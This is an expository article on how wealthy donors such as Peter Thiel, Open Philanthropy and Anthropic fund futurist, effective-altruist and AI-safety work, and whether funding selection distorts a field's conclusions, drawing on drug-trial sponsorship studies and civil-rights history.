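# Wealthy donors and the risk of distortion in futurist and existential-risk movements

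## Who pays for futurist and existential-risk work

Futurist and existential-risk movements are loosely linked groups of researchers, writers and campaigners who think that technology could transform or end human life. Most of their organisations are charities or university institutes with little to sell, so they depend on donations. Since about 2000, a small number of rich people, many of whom made their money in technology, have provided much of their funding.

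Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes transhumanists as "people enthusiastic about radically improving human biology and lifespans". Life extension, the attempt to slow or reverse ageing, overlaps with transhumanism. Work on existential risk deals with dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing harm on that scale, through technical research and work on laws and company rules.

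Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It became known for causes such as mosquito nets, where a donor can estimate the cost of saving a life. Part of the movement then turned to the far future. *The moral value of the far future* (2014), a blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes how some altruists conclude that preventing extinction should come first, because most of the people a gift today could help have not been born yet. By the time MIT Technology Review published *Inside effective altruism* (2022), this view, called longtermism, had moved from the fringe of the movement to its forefront.

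The movements share people, history and funders. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace AI safety from transhumanist mailing lists through the "rationalists", an online community devoted to clearer thinking, to effective altruism. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn's giving, put most of its 2025 money into AI, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* also lists grants for biosecurity, fertility and longevity.

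### Why governments, universities and small donors stayed away

Preventing extinction is hard to fund because it benefits everyone. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a minister's lecture at the University of Tasmania, gives five reasons why societies spend too little on it. People not yet born have the most to lose but cannot vote or buy insurance. Each country waits for others to pay because it benefits either way. Firms profit much more from powerful technologies than from safeguards. Nobody can estimate the odds from past records, as insurers can for house fires. A politician who prevents a catastrophe has no visible result to point to. The argument applies less well to life extension, since people would be eager to buy a treatment for ageing and vote for it.

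Academic funders are cautious about both futurist and existential-risk work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it studied extinction and human enhancement before either was a respectable subject. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that academic funders preferred work with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and that the institute began with none of these. By Sandberg's figures, 60 per cent of its funding from 2005 to 2016 came through an Oxford school endowed by the computing entrepreneur James Martin, 20 per cent from the insurance company Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors.

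The institute also received public money, which came with conditions. An early project on human enhancement, funded by the European Union, required set "deliverables". A comment that Sandberg reprints attributes the institute's scattered output to a lack of unrestricted funds, which forced staff to seek academic grants that required less relevant work. The influence of wealthy donors should therefore be compared with the effects of these grants rather than with research free from funders' demands.

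There have been too few small donors to match the large funders. Longview Philanthropy reported that 2,171 people gave $1.5 million, an average of about $690, to its Emerging Challenges Fund in 2025. The fund pools donations and is open to anyone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34 million in grants that year. Longview is closing the Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

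A rich individual can ignore most of these obstacles. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets its money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Its *Hits-Based Giving* makes a principle of accepting a high risk of failure when the possible benefit is large enough. It treats a grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths as equal to one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000, because the expected number is the same. A philanthropist can back an odd idea for decades without having to justify failures to voters, as a government must, or to shareholders, as a company must. But this also means that no voter or shareholder can object when the philanthropist is wrong.

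### The succession of funders

| Period | Funder | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| From the mid-2000s | Peter Thiel, technology investor | The Singularity Institute, an early AI safety group |
| 2000s and 2010s | Jeffrey Epstein, financier and convicted sex offender | Scientists and futurists |
| From 2015 | Elon Musk, and later Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain | The Future of Life Institute and others |
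| From 2016 | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | Most parts of the AI safety field |
| 2022 | The FTX Future Fund, set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried | Longtermist projects |
| 2026 | Staff of the AI company Anthropic | New and existing charities, including some that evaluate or criticise AI companies |

Funding for this work was small for a long time. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety worldwide in 2019. The FTX Future Fund then made large commitments, but the FTX exchange declared bankruptcy in November 2022 (Crary, 2023). Funding has since grown well past its earlier level. Manifund lists five funders that each expect to give $100 million or more in 2026, and Coefficient Giving is by far the largest.

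Governments have also begun to pay. The UK AI Security Institute runs a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, to which companies and private donors contribute. Two American agencies offer universities awards of about $1.5 million for research on controlling and understanding AI.

### How a gift works

Donor relations is the work of finding donors, asking them for money, reporting to them and keeping their trust. It begins with an approach, as when Bostrom learnt from a colleague that James Martin planned to fund future-minded research at Oxford, and made a case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, which Ough repeats with some caution, Bostrom also sat next to Martin at a dinner for big donors. In 2005 Martin gave the university over £70 million, then its largest gift, and a small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years.

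Today funders often approach potential grantees first. At Coefficient Giving, an investigator usually identifies a promising person or organisation and starts a conversation, and open calls for proposals are the exception. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, does not answer most unsolicited proposals. Funders also look for donors. Coefficient Giving seeks partners who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview offers its advisory service to people who give at least $1 million.

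Applicants then explain what the money would do and how anyone could tell whether it had worked. Coefficient Giving's investigators consider how much good the project would do if it fully succeeded and how much harm it would do if it were badly misguided, and they forecast its chances of success. Senior leaders formally approve each recommendation but often defer to the specialist, and one grant went from proposal to approval in three days.

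Before signing a grant agreement, the recipient should carry out due diligence by finding out who the donor is and where the money comes from. If the donor later goes bankrupt, the recipient may face a clawback, a legal demand to return money already paid. The funder also has to check beforehand for conflicts of interest, which are financial or personal ties that could bias a judgement or make a reasonable outsider trust it less. Coefficient Giving asks staff to disclose such ties, and its lawyers may then recommend an independent reviewer or ask the investigator to step aside.

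The grant agreement fixes the amount and the permitted uses. A recipient may spend an unrestricted grant on any part of its charitable work, but must spend a restricted grant on a stated use. Coefficient Giving's three-year, $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, was for general support, so BlueDot could decide how to divide it. The European Union's money for the Oxford enhancement project was restricted. Agreements also cover overheads, which Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* limits to 10 per cent of a project's direct costs for universities.

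Donors may also give through intermediaries. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity into which a donor pays irrevocably. The donor takes the tax deduction immediately but can recommend grants years later. In regranting, a donor gives a budget to chosen individuals or funds, who decide which projects receive it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets about 40 people approve quick grants from budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. For its main rounds, it uses the S-process, which turns several evaluators' estimates of marginal value into grants.

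Reporting requirements can be light. Coefficient Giving requires no formal written reports by default, and when the law does, its staff do not use them to decide whether to renew a grant. They rely on conversations with the grantee and, as the grant nears its end, a new investigation. An unrestricted grant lets the recipient choose how to spend the money, but if it covers most of the budget, the organisation depends on the funder's renewal decision to keep paying salaries.

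### A donor's choice and distortion

Suppose a retired engineer gives $5 million to search for asteroids that might strike the Earth. Other dangers may be more urgent, but the engineer cares about asteroids and says so openly. The money goes to astronomers who already wanted to do the search, and they report whatever they find. This is an ordinary choice of cause, like giving to a cancer hospital instead of an opera house, and even if it is a poor choice, that doesn't make the research corrupt.

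An institute's researchers might finish a paper showing that a policy their main donor favours would probably fail, two months before the grant is up for renewal. The director could then shelve the paper "until things are calmer" and never publish it, even though the donor never asked for this, has never heard of the paper, and might have welcomed it.

The second case is distortion, a change in what a movement studies, concludes or says that comes from donors' actual or expected wishes rather than from evidence or the movement's own judgement. A blameless donor can cause it, because people may act on what they expect the donor to want. The director's act was self-censorship, the withholding of work or criticism for fear of losing present or future funding. Drezner predicts something similar in existential-risk research. Without more money from foundations, he writes, scholars will gravitate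 to the plutocrats and "resist speaking truth to money".

The engineer's gift could also lead to distortion. Suppose an institute that considers pandemics the greater danger takes the money and then, without new evidence, begins to rank asteroids first in its publications. The institute has let the gift change its conclusions, even though the donor has done nothing different.

Funding also has a selection effect. A field can shift without anyone in it changing their views, because some researchers find funding and others do not. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told MIT Technology Review that a few key funders "either consciously or unconsciously select for the ideas that most resonate" with them. A donor's freedom to choose what to fund is harmless in the asteroid case, but it may matter more where a handful of donors pay for nearly everything.

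### Three questions to ask of a gift

What did the donor want? What did the recipient change? What would have happened without the money?

Amlin paid the Oxford institute £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 to study whether insurers create a shared danger when they all rely on the same imperfect models of catastrophe. The institute helped produce a scoring system for such risks. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and the institute later handed it on. The money plainly and openly influenced the choice of subject, but nothing in Sandberg's account suggests that it influenced a conclusion. Without it, the institute would probably have had fewer staff or needed to seek more academic grants.

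Evidence on the first two questions is uneven. Donors often state their aims, and a new research programme is easy to see. But an unpublished paper leaves no public trace, so a lack of known cases of self-censorship proves little.

The third question is the hardest because it concerns what would have happened without the grant. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher called Alice. If ten other teams are pursuing the same line of work, they might have found Alice's results anyway, and her grant achieved less than its output suggests. Other donors also affect the answer. They may give less because they expect a large donor to cover the need, which is called crowding out. They may also follow one another. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (2022), which covers science funding in general, found that two funders who share one recipient are 135 times more likely to share another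 than two funders picked at random. A recipient with several funders may therefore be less independent than their number suggests, if they all like the same things.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether Open Philanthropy should have granted $30 million to OpenAI. Critics in the AI safety movement say the grant sped up the technology they feared. Defenders reply, as Campos and Schiff report, that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. These two defences are in tension, because an organisation that could easily find the money elsewhere had less reason to give up influence for it.

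## How funding can bias a field of honest researchers

A field can come to believe something false because of who funded its research, even if no donor asked for a particular result and no researcher distorted one. A well-documented case comes from heart medicine. An irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, sets off most heart attacks, and in the 1970s some cardiologists began to hope that drugs that suppressed the arrhythmia would prevent the attack. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might themselves threaten patients' lives. The Harvard group tested whether a drug reduced deaths, which takes years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead tested whether it made the heartbeat regular, which takes days or weeks and costs far less.

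Drug companies gave contracts to researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, recount how the companies also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the American drug regulator should evaluate such drugs. The companies neither fought the sceptics nor funded them. When Winkle found signs that the drugs could kill and began to test them more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept to the quick measure published a great deal, wrote the textbooks and sat on the regulator's panels, and cardiologists with no industry money eventually adopted it too. In 1989, a large randomised trial showed that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

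Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after taking industry money, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. The companies had hired researchers for views those researchers already held.

### Holman and Bruner's model

A sceptic could answer that the money must have swayed these cardiologists without their noticing. To rule that out, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers whose beliefs cannot respond to funding at all. They adapted a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, and it works like this:

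1. Each researcher chooses between two treatments: no drug, which truly succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and the drug, which truly succeeds 45 per cent of the time. Nobody in the community knows these figures.
2. In every round, each researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever treatment looks better so far. Researchers then revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
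3. Researchers measure success differently. One person's method might make the drug appear to work 49 per cent of the time and another's 42 per cent. The model draws these apparent rates at random from a bell curve around the true rate, and the variance of the curve, σ², stands for how much methods differ.
4. In each round there is a 2 per cent chance that someone leaves and a newcomer arrives. The newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher. The chance of copying researcher *k* is *E*ₖ / Σ*E*ₙ, or *k*'s share of all the trials the community runs.
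5. A sponsor pays for *F* extra trials per round by anyone whose method flatters the drug by more than a threshold, *T*. With *T* at three percentage points, the sponsor funds everyone whose method puts the drug's success rate above 48 per cent.

A researcher who would run 75 trials without funding runs 175 when *F* is 100, so colleagues see more of that researcher's data. The researcher also becomes two and a third times as likely to train the next newcomer as an unfunded colleague of equal ability.

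In Holman and Bruner's simulations, even modest funding from a sponsor made the research community significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding made it less likely still. The sponsor had no such influence when every researcher used the same method, because it then had no methods to choose between. But even without a sponsor, differences in method led every researcher to end up using the worse treatment in many runs.

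Holman and Bruner then added an independent funder, modelled on the American government's science agencies, which supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials per round. This made matters worse, because industry money helped researchers qualify. Productivity starts out evenly spread between 50 and 100 trials, so half of the researchers without industry money pass the threshold. The sponsor's grant in this simulation is worth 20 trials, so a researcher with industry money needs only 55 of their own, and 90 per cent pass. The independent funder is trying to reward merit but ends up favouring researchers the sponsor already supports. When Holman and Bruner made it ignore industry-funded trials, the community did significantly better.

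In this highly simplified model, researchers never ask whether a colleague's method is any good or change their own, and the sponsor knows exactly how much each method favors the drug. A real donor has to rely on reputation and past papers, which would probably slow the process without reversing it. The missing check on methods matters more. In cardiology, doctors could count deaths, and once they did, the error came to light within a few years. Researchers who study human extinction cannot count extinctions, so a biased method could last much longer among them.

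### A simplified example

This example uses invented numbers and is far cruder than Holman and Bruner's model, since it leaves out experiments, learning and chance. Half of the researchers in a field use a method that puts some risk at 60 per cent, and the other half use one that puts it at 40 per cent. A donor prefers the second method and gives money that doubles the size of that group with each academic generation, while the first group stays the same size.

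| Generation | Share using the 40% method | Average estimate of the risk | Chance that two researchers picked at random disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| First | 67% | 46.7% | 44% |
| Second | 80% | 44% | 32% |
| Third | 89% | 42.2% | 20% |

Nobody in the field has changed their mind, but someone who surveyed the experts every generation would see the estimate fall by almost eight points and agreement grow, and might reasonably take that for progress.

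Doubling is a strong assumption. If the donor's money gave the second group an advantage of only 10 per cent per generation, its share after three generations would be 57 per cent and the average estimate would be 48.6 per cent. The group would need about 22 generations to reach a share of 89 per cent. Selection therefore matters most in a young field that grows quickly on one donor's money.

### What drug trials add

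Medicine has the best data on sponsorship because thousands of trials address similar questions with different funders. In 2017 the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane updated its review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which covers 75 papers. Each paper compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funders. The reviewers pooled the comparisons as risk ratios, where a ratio of 1 means that sponsorship makes no difference.

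Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers). If 50 in every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 in every 100 industry studies would. Industry-sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, and the confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to support any conclusion.

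The industry studies did no worse than the others on the usual checklist for bias, and they were better at blinding (hiding from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment). Their bias toward sponsors' products must therefore come from something the checklist does not cover. The reviewers gave several possible sources in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), including the framing of the question, the design of the study and "spin" in the conclusions. A company can choose a question whose answer it expects to like, then run an impeccable trial. But the choice of question does not explain everything. The conclusions of industry studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies did (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98), which suggests that some people were overstating their findings.

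Oostrom (2024) compared double-blind randomised trials of the same antidepressants and antipsychotics under different sponsors, and found that a drug looked more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. Because the comparison was between trials of the same drug, the difference can't be explained by companies paying for trials of drugs they already have good reason to believe in.

These effect sizes do not apply to existential-risk research. A philanthropist who funds work on pandemics is not selling a product that the research evaluates, and much of the research consists of argument, which readers can check. The essay *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* addresses the second point. A grant cannot make a sound argument unsound, but philosophers with industry ties may still neglect some questions, dwell on weak objections and dismiss strong ones in a few sentences, and readers of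 the finished paper do not see those choices.

### Channelling and movement capture

Sociologists have long argued about how patrons influence a movement's tactics and beliefs. Some earlier sociologists thought rich backers create movements by paying professionals to run them, while others thought they fund movements to tame them. J. Craig Jenkins, who studied foundation grants to the American civil rights movement with Craig Eckert in the 1980s, proposed a third account, known as channelling. The foundations arrived after black protesters had built the movement, and they gave mostly to its moderate, professional organisations. Those organisations grew, and more of the movement's effort went into lawsuits, lobbying and administration.

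This is Holman and Bruner's mechanism with organisations in place of researchers, since the balance can shift without any group abandoning its tactics. Jenkins saw the outcome as partly good, because professional organisations were good at defending and enforcing what the protesters had won.

In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Francis makes a stronger charge, which she calls movement capture. In the early twentieth century the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) campaigned above all against lynching and mob violence. After 1930 it turned to segregated schooling, the campaign that ended in the Supreme Court's *Brown v. Board of Education* ruling of 1954. Francis argues that funders "used their financial leverage" to bring about the change. The most important was the American Fund for Public Service, or Garland Fund, which Charles Garland financed with his inheritance.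 If Francis is right, this was distortion rather than selection, because an organisation changed its agenda to suit a donor.

Other historians read the episode differently. John Fabian Witt, in a published exchange with Francis, argued that the NAACP's leaders were pursuing their own strategy and used the fund at least as much as it used them. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP through the 1920s, sat on the fund's board. The fund promised $100,000 but paid only part of it because the Depression ruined its investments. Mark Tushnet's history of the school litigation describes lawyers who kept revising the plan to fit their cases and their budget. The NAACP also kept fighting racial violence, lobbying Congress for a federal law against lynching throughout the 1930s.

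These objections seriously weaken the claim that a donor gave the NAACP orders, but they are less effective against the claim that money determined which of several plans it could staff. To test the second claim, a historian would need to know what Johnson and his colleagues would have done with $100,000 and no conditions. The record is ambiguous because Johnson had a role in both the NAACP and the fund. Someone who wrote an internal memo in favour of school lawsuits might have believed in them, or might have made a good guess about what the fund would approve.

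### Anthropic's offer to social scientists

In June 2026 Anthropic committed $200 million to research on how AI will affect jobs and the economy. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* that the money would support trials and evaluations of public policies that the company considers promising. In July Anthropic published the detailed terms in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), which has five priorities: AI in the workplace, retraining, income support, giving workers a stake in AI's profits, and public investment. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, none will be below $1 million, and only institutions may apply.

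A year earlier, the company had planned 20 to 50 grants of up to $50,000 each, according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*. At the new scale, $200 million would pay for between seven and forty projects.

The offer reached social scientists at a bad time for their other funding. Matias (2026) quotes a New York Times essay in which Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and James Evans predict that if the AI industry paid for social science and the National Science Foundation, the main public funder, no longer did, this would "skew public debate". Farrell (2026) says in *How should social science think about AI?* that the essay is about the growing part AI companies play in shaping academic research.

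In September 2026, the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor asked in *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* what the "funding-starved social sciences" would lose by accepting it (O'Connor, 2026). She has studied how the tobacco industry and others influenced science. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, an open letter to philosophy journals, she and Craig Callender explain that a business need not buy results, because it can fund only the areas of inquiry whose findings suit it. A soft-drink company can fund research on exercise, and a social media company can fund research on the users who spread misinformation but not on the platforms. Every study may be sound, but the public still hears a lot about exercise and little about sugar.

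Anthropic's fund fits this pattern poorly in one respect. Anthropic invites studies of taxes on corporate profits, computing power and automation, some of which it would have to pay, and studies of workplaces where employees help design how AI is used. A company that wanted only convenient findings would be unlikely to ask which tax on its own industry works best. Anthropic also welcomes proposals outside its five priorities.

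In other respects the grant programme fits Holman and Bruner's model better. Many of the policies to be tested come from Anthropic's policy framework, published in June. Nearly all of the listed research is about how society should adapt to AI, and very little is about whether companies should release the technology more slowly. An economist who doubts that AI will displace many workers has less to apply for than one who expects upheaval. The size of the grants also favours teams that run large field experiments, which can spend $10 million, over historians of earlier technologies and theorists of labour markets, who usually cannot. The experimenters will hire the doctoral students, who will learn to run experiments. This is the fourth step of the model, and it can happen without ill will from anyone at Anthropic.

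Money may also draw researchers away from subjects unrelated to AI. Tax Research UK's *Who will fund the economic heretics* (2026) argues that academic attention is scarce, so if AI offers funding, prestige and careers, economists will drift towards it without any censorship, leaving fewer to study inequality or climate.

There is only limited evidence that AI companies' money has already shifted a field. *Industrial Illusions* (Prochaska 2026) compared two conferences on how people use computers. CHI received $50,000 from Google and money from many other companies. CSCW had few industry sponsors, and the largest one the paper mentions, Google DeepMind, gave less than $10,000. In 2023, about 19 per cent of the papers at each conference were about AI. By 2026, the share was 42 per cent at CHI and 31 per cent at CSCW. About 13 per cent of CHI's AI papers in 2026 were critical of the technology,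 compared with 24 per cent of CSCW's.

Prochaska, who used an AI model to sort the papers by title and abstract, calls the figures very rough and invites others to check them. The critical share had risen from 7 per cent in 2023 at CHI, the conference with more industry money, but had not changed at CSCW, which is awkward for the theory. The gap between the conferences is older than the current wave of AI money, and it may simply reflect who attends them.

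O'Connor and Callender want journals to require authors to disclose their ties to industry. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, replied that disclosure was harmless but that refusing to review industry-connected papers would be "something else entirely". Callender answered that the letter's only request was for transparency. Disclosure helps a reader judge a single paper, but it does little about selection, because a reader cannot discount papers that were never written for lack of money.

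### When selection improves a field

The donor in the worked example may have been right. If the true risk is 40 per cent, the field's average began ten points too high, and three generations of the donor's money brought it to within about two points of the truth. Academic committees also choose which research to fund, and for years they selected against research on extinction, as the Future of Humanity Institute found when it looked for grants. In Holman and Bruner's own simulations, communities with no sponsor often settled on the worse treatment. Research funding serves its purpose when a donor recognises a better method early and backs it while the profession overlooks it.

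The disagreement is about what the donor selects for. The sponsor in Holman and Bruner's model picks methods that make the drug look good, whether or not it works, while a well-informed donor picks methods for their accuracy. Outsiders will struggle to tell these donors apart because both mostly fund people they agree with and sincerely believe they are backing the best work.

How a donor responds to unwelcome results reveals more than what the donor says. A company that had valued Winkle's judgement for its own sake would have kept paying when Winkle reported that the drugs might kill. One cancelled contract could have many causes. But if a donor spends ten years renewing nearly all the researchers with agreeable findings and dropping most of the others, and the two groups' work is equally good, the donor is selecting for conclusions. This test requires someone to judge the quality of the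 work without knowing the findings. It also misses researchers who censored themselves by not reporting unwelcome results.

Researchers can also make short-term predictions. If the researchers a donor funds forecast next year's events in their field better than those the donor turned down, the donor is probably good at recognizing sound methods. That is still far from proof that the funded researchers are right about extinction, because two people can agree on everything AI systems will do in the coming year while one puts the chance of catastrophe at 60 per cent and the other at 40.

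People on both sides of the argument now mostly guess at how much a donor influences a field. A donor could measure this by choosing by lottery among proposals that only just pass or only just fail, then following the funded and unfunded applicants for some years. The comparison would show how much the money changes who publishes, who trains students and what the field as a whole comes to estimate. It would not show which estimate is correct.

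Until such evidence exists, it makes sense to worry in proportion to the donor's share of the field's money. If a donor who pays for a tenth of the research backs a poor method, other funders can support its rivals, but a donor who pays for most of the research can leave those rivals without any funder. New donors may not help much if they choose whom to fund by publications, staff and reputation, because the first donor's money has paid for all of these. They would have to ask what each researcher had achieved without that money, as the more successful version of Holman and Bruner's public funder did.

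## Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute

In the mid-2000s few people worked on the dangers of advanced AI, so one donor could pay for a large share of their work. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was one of the field's first organisations. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 20-year-old writer on AI, founded it in July 2000. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's, after which, he argued, nobody could forecast events.

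The founders meant to build such an intelligence themselves. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that until 2006 the institute gave its purpose on tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" meant safe and good for people. Yudkowsky had concluded between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, so somebody would have to design it to do so.

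### The first gifts

The institute had very little money. A three-month fundraising drive in 2004 raised $35,000. In February 2005 the staff moved from the Atlanta area to Silicon Valley, where rich people were already interested in such ideas. Parloff (2014), in *Peter Thiel disagrees with you*, puts Thiel's share of the 2002 sale of PayPal, the payments company he co-founded, at about $55 million.

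Yudkowsky and Thiel had overlapping social circles. In 2000 Yudkowsky rushed to release a paper on designing a superhuman AI in time for a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group that Thiel also came to support. Within eleven months of the move to California, Thiel agreed to back a fundraising drive, and he became one of the Singularity Institute's advisers.

From 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, Thiel matched donations to the institute up to a total of $100,000. Supporters gave the full amount, so the drive brought in $200,000. The encyclopedia article *Singularity Institute* (2011) lists the planned uses as more full-time staff, another research fellow and a conference at Stanford.

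A match encourages small donors to give now, because each dollar they give brings in another. If the large donor would have given the whole sum anyway, the match adds less than it appears to. Still, the supporters' own half was nearly three times what the 2004 drive had raised, and it came in faster, though the institute's new location and growing reputation may explain some of the increase. The institute also had a tax reason to want small gifts. Under American law, a public charity generally has to show that a good part of its support comes from the general public, so small donations helped the institute accept larger ones from someone like Thiel and remain a public charity.

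Thiel explained his reasons to the journalist Ronald Bailey in September 2007, in Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*. He called the institute "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". He said he gave to worthwhile causes for which there was no market. In his view, their horizons of 20 to 40 years were too long for companies, and the causes were often too unconventional for governments and universities. He cared at least as much about ageing. In 2006 he had pledged $3.5 million in matching funds to the Methuselah Foundation, which supports anti-ageing research. This was 35 times what he offered the institute that winter.

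Thiel also wanted technology to move faster. Bailey asked about the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had argued that humanity should give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous. Thiel called Joy's argument "not even wrong". If virtuous people gave up these technologies, he argued, evil people would develop them, and only a totalitarian world-state could enforce a ban. He thought the best course was to "hit the accelerator really hard". But he granted that the technologies had dangers and that it was good to make sure they turned out well.

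### How much Thiel gave

The later gifts are harder to trace. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's study of the institute's tax returns, gives Thiel's contribution for 2007. Open Philanthropy (2011) hosts notes of a conversation between the institute and GiveWell that cover the year before February 2011.

| Period | Thiel's gift | What it amounted to |
|---|---|---|
| Winter of 2005–06 | $100,000 | Half of a $200,000 drive |
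| 2007 | $125,000 | 39% of $323,000 in large gifts |
| Year to February 2011 | $250,000 | Between 36% and 50% of the $500,000 to $700,000 raised |

The figure for 2007 is lower than the publicity suggests. That May, the institute announced a $400,000 matching challenge backed by Thiel. The Live Forever Club, a longevity website, reports that he supplied half the matching money, which would be $200,000. Both figures could be right, because how much a matching donor pays depends on how much others give, and some of the money may have arrived in another year.

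By 2013 the institute had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and under that name it also had contact with Jeffrey Epstein. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists the Thiel Foundation's total as $1,627,000. The three gifts in the table add up to $475,000, or 29 per cent of the total. At his 2010 rate, Thiel could have given the other $1.15 million in less than five years, so the total is plausible, but MIRI is the main source for it. MIRI includes matching funds in its active donors' totals, and if it did the same for Thiel, he gave less than the listed total.

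The sum mattered much more to the institute than to Thiel. ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation*, a digest of the foundation's tax filings, shows $5.7 million in charitable spending for 2011, and $250,000 is about 4 per cent of that. The institute had less than a year's expenses in the bank. In 2009 it reported a theft of $118,803, nearly as much as Thiel had given in 2007. If he had stopped giving, the staff would have had to make cuts at once.

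### The Singularity Summits

Thiel also helped the institute find an audience. The institute founded the Singularity Summit with him and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and ran the annual conference from 2006 to 2012. The announcement of the first summit, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, lists Thiel and Yudkowsky as speakers alongside the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, Nick Bostrom and Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory. Appearing with such speakers was valuable to the institute, which had few academic credentials of its own.

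The 2007 Summit opened with a party at Thiel's San Francisco townhouse, where Bailey saw perhaps 100 people from the technology world chatting over wine and canapés. A rich guest at such a party meets the staff, sees that a successful investor takes them seriously, and can hear respected scientists discuss the subject the next day. Nobody has to ask for money at the party, since fundraising staff can follow up later.

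Admission to the Summit was free in the first two years. The institute reported that the 2007 Summit cost $101,577, which Thiel's gift that year would have covered. From 2008 the institute charged for tickets and accepted sponsorship, and by 2010 the conference made a surplus. The study of the institute's tax returns counts future fundraising among the conference's benefits. Its author had expected to find a loss-making conference and a broad base of small donors, found neither, and decided to donate.

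The Summits may have changed the institute's priorities, since staff who organise a conference have less time for research. But the institute sought publicity before it had Thiel's money. In 2004 it launched a website about robot morality to coincide with the film *I, Robot*, and it sponsored transhumanist conferences in 2004 and 2005. Thiel's support made its outreach much bigger and brought in richer people.

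### The "Audacious Optimism" dinner

In December 2010 Thiel invited about 200 wealthy people to a dinner at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. The evening was called "Audacious Optimism", and press reports also used the name "Breakthrough Philanthropy". Representatives of eight organisations spoke for about five minutes each:

- the Singularity Institute
- the Foresight Institute
- Humanity Plus, a transhumanist group
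- the SENS Foundation, which works on reversing ageing
- the Seasteading Institute, which wants to build independent cities at sea
- Singularity University
- the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre
- the X Prize Foundation, which offers prizes for inventions

Thiel's foundation promised to match what guests gave before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation. In Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes*, Wade Roush calculated that Thiel would have to give at most $1.6 million, if 200 guests gave $8,000 each. At that maximum, each organisation would receive $200,000 from the guests and $200,000 from Thiel.

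The low cap made sense as a way to introduce donors to the groups. Thiel would add only $1,000 to a guest's $20,000 gift to one group, but he would fully match gifts of $1,000 to each of the eight. The offer therefore encouraged guests to try causes they knew little about, and it left each organisation with a list of rich people who had given once and might give again.

Thiel told the guests that the groups' aims might sound "really weird and really strange", and that this was natural for work nobody had done before. He was using his reputation to make supporting them less embarrassing. According to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser*, he also hoped that talk of new technology would counter American pessimism after the financial crisis.

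The dinner was where a donor's wishes could most easily have influenced what the recipients said. Its theme was optimism and speakers had five minutes, so they had good reason to talk about benefits. Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, planned to describe the environmental and medical promise of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's colleagues also believed that AI could bring enormous benefits, so they could have given a hopeful talk without misleading anyone. But an audience that hears mainly about the benefits may be surprised, years later, when the same people call for the work to stop.

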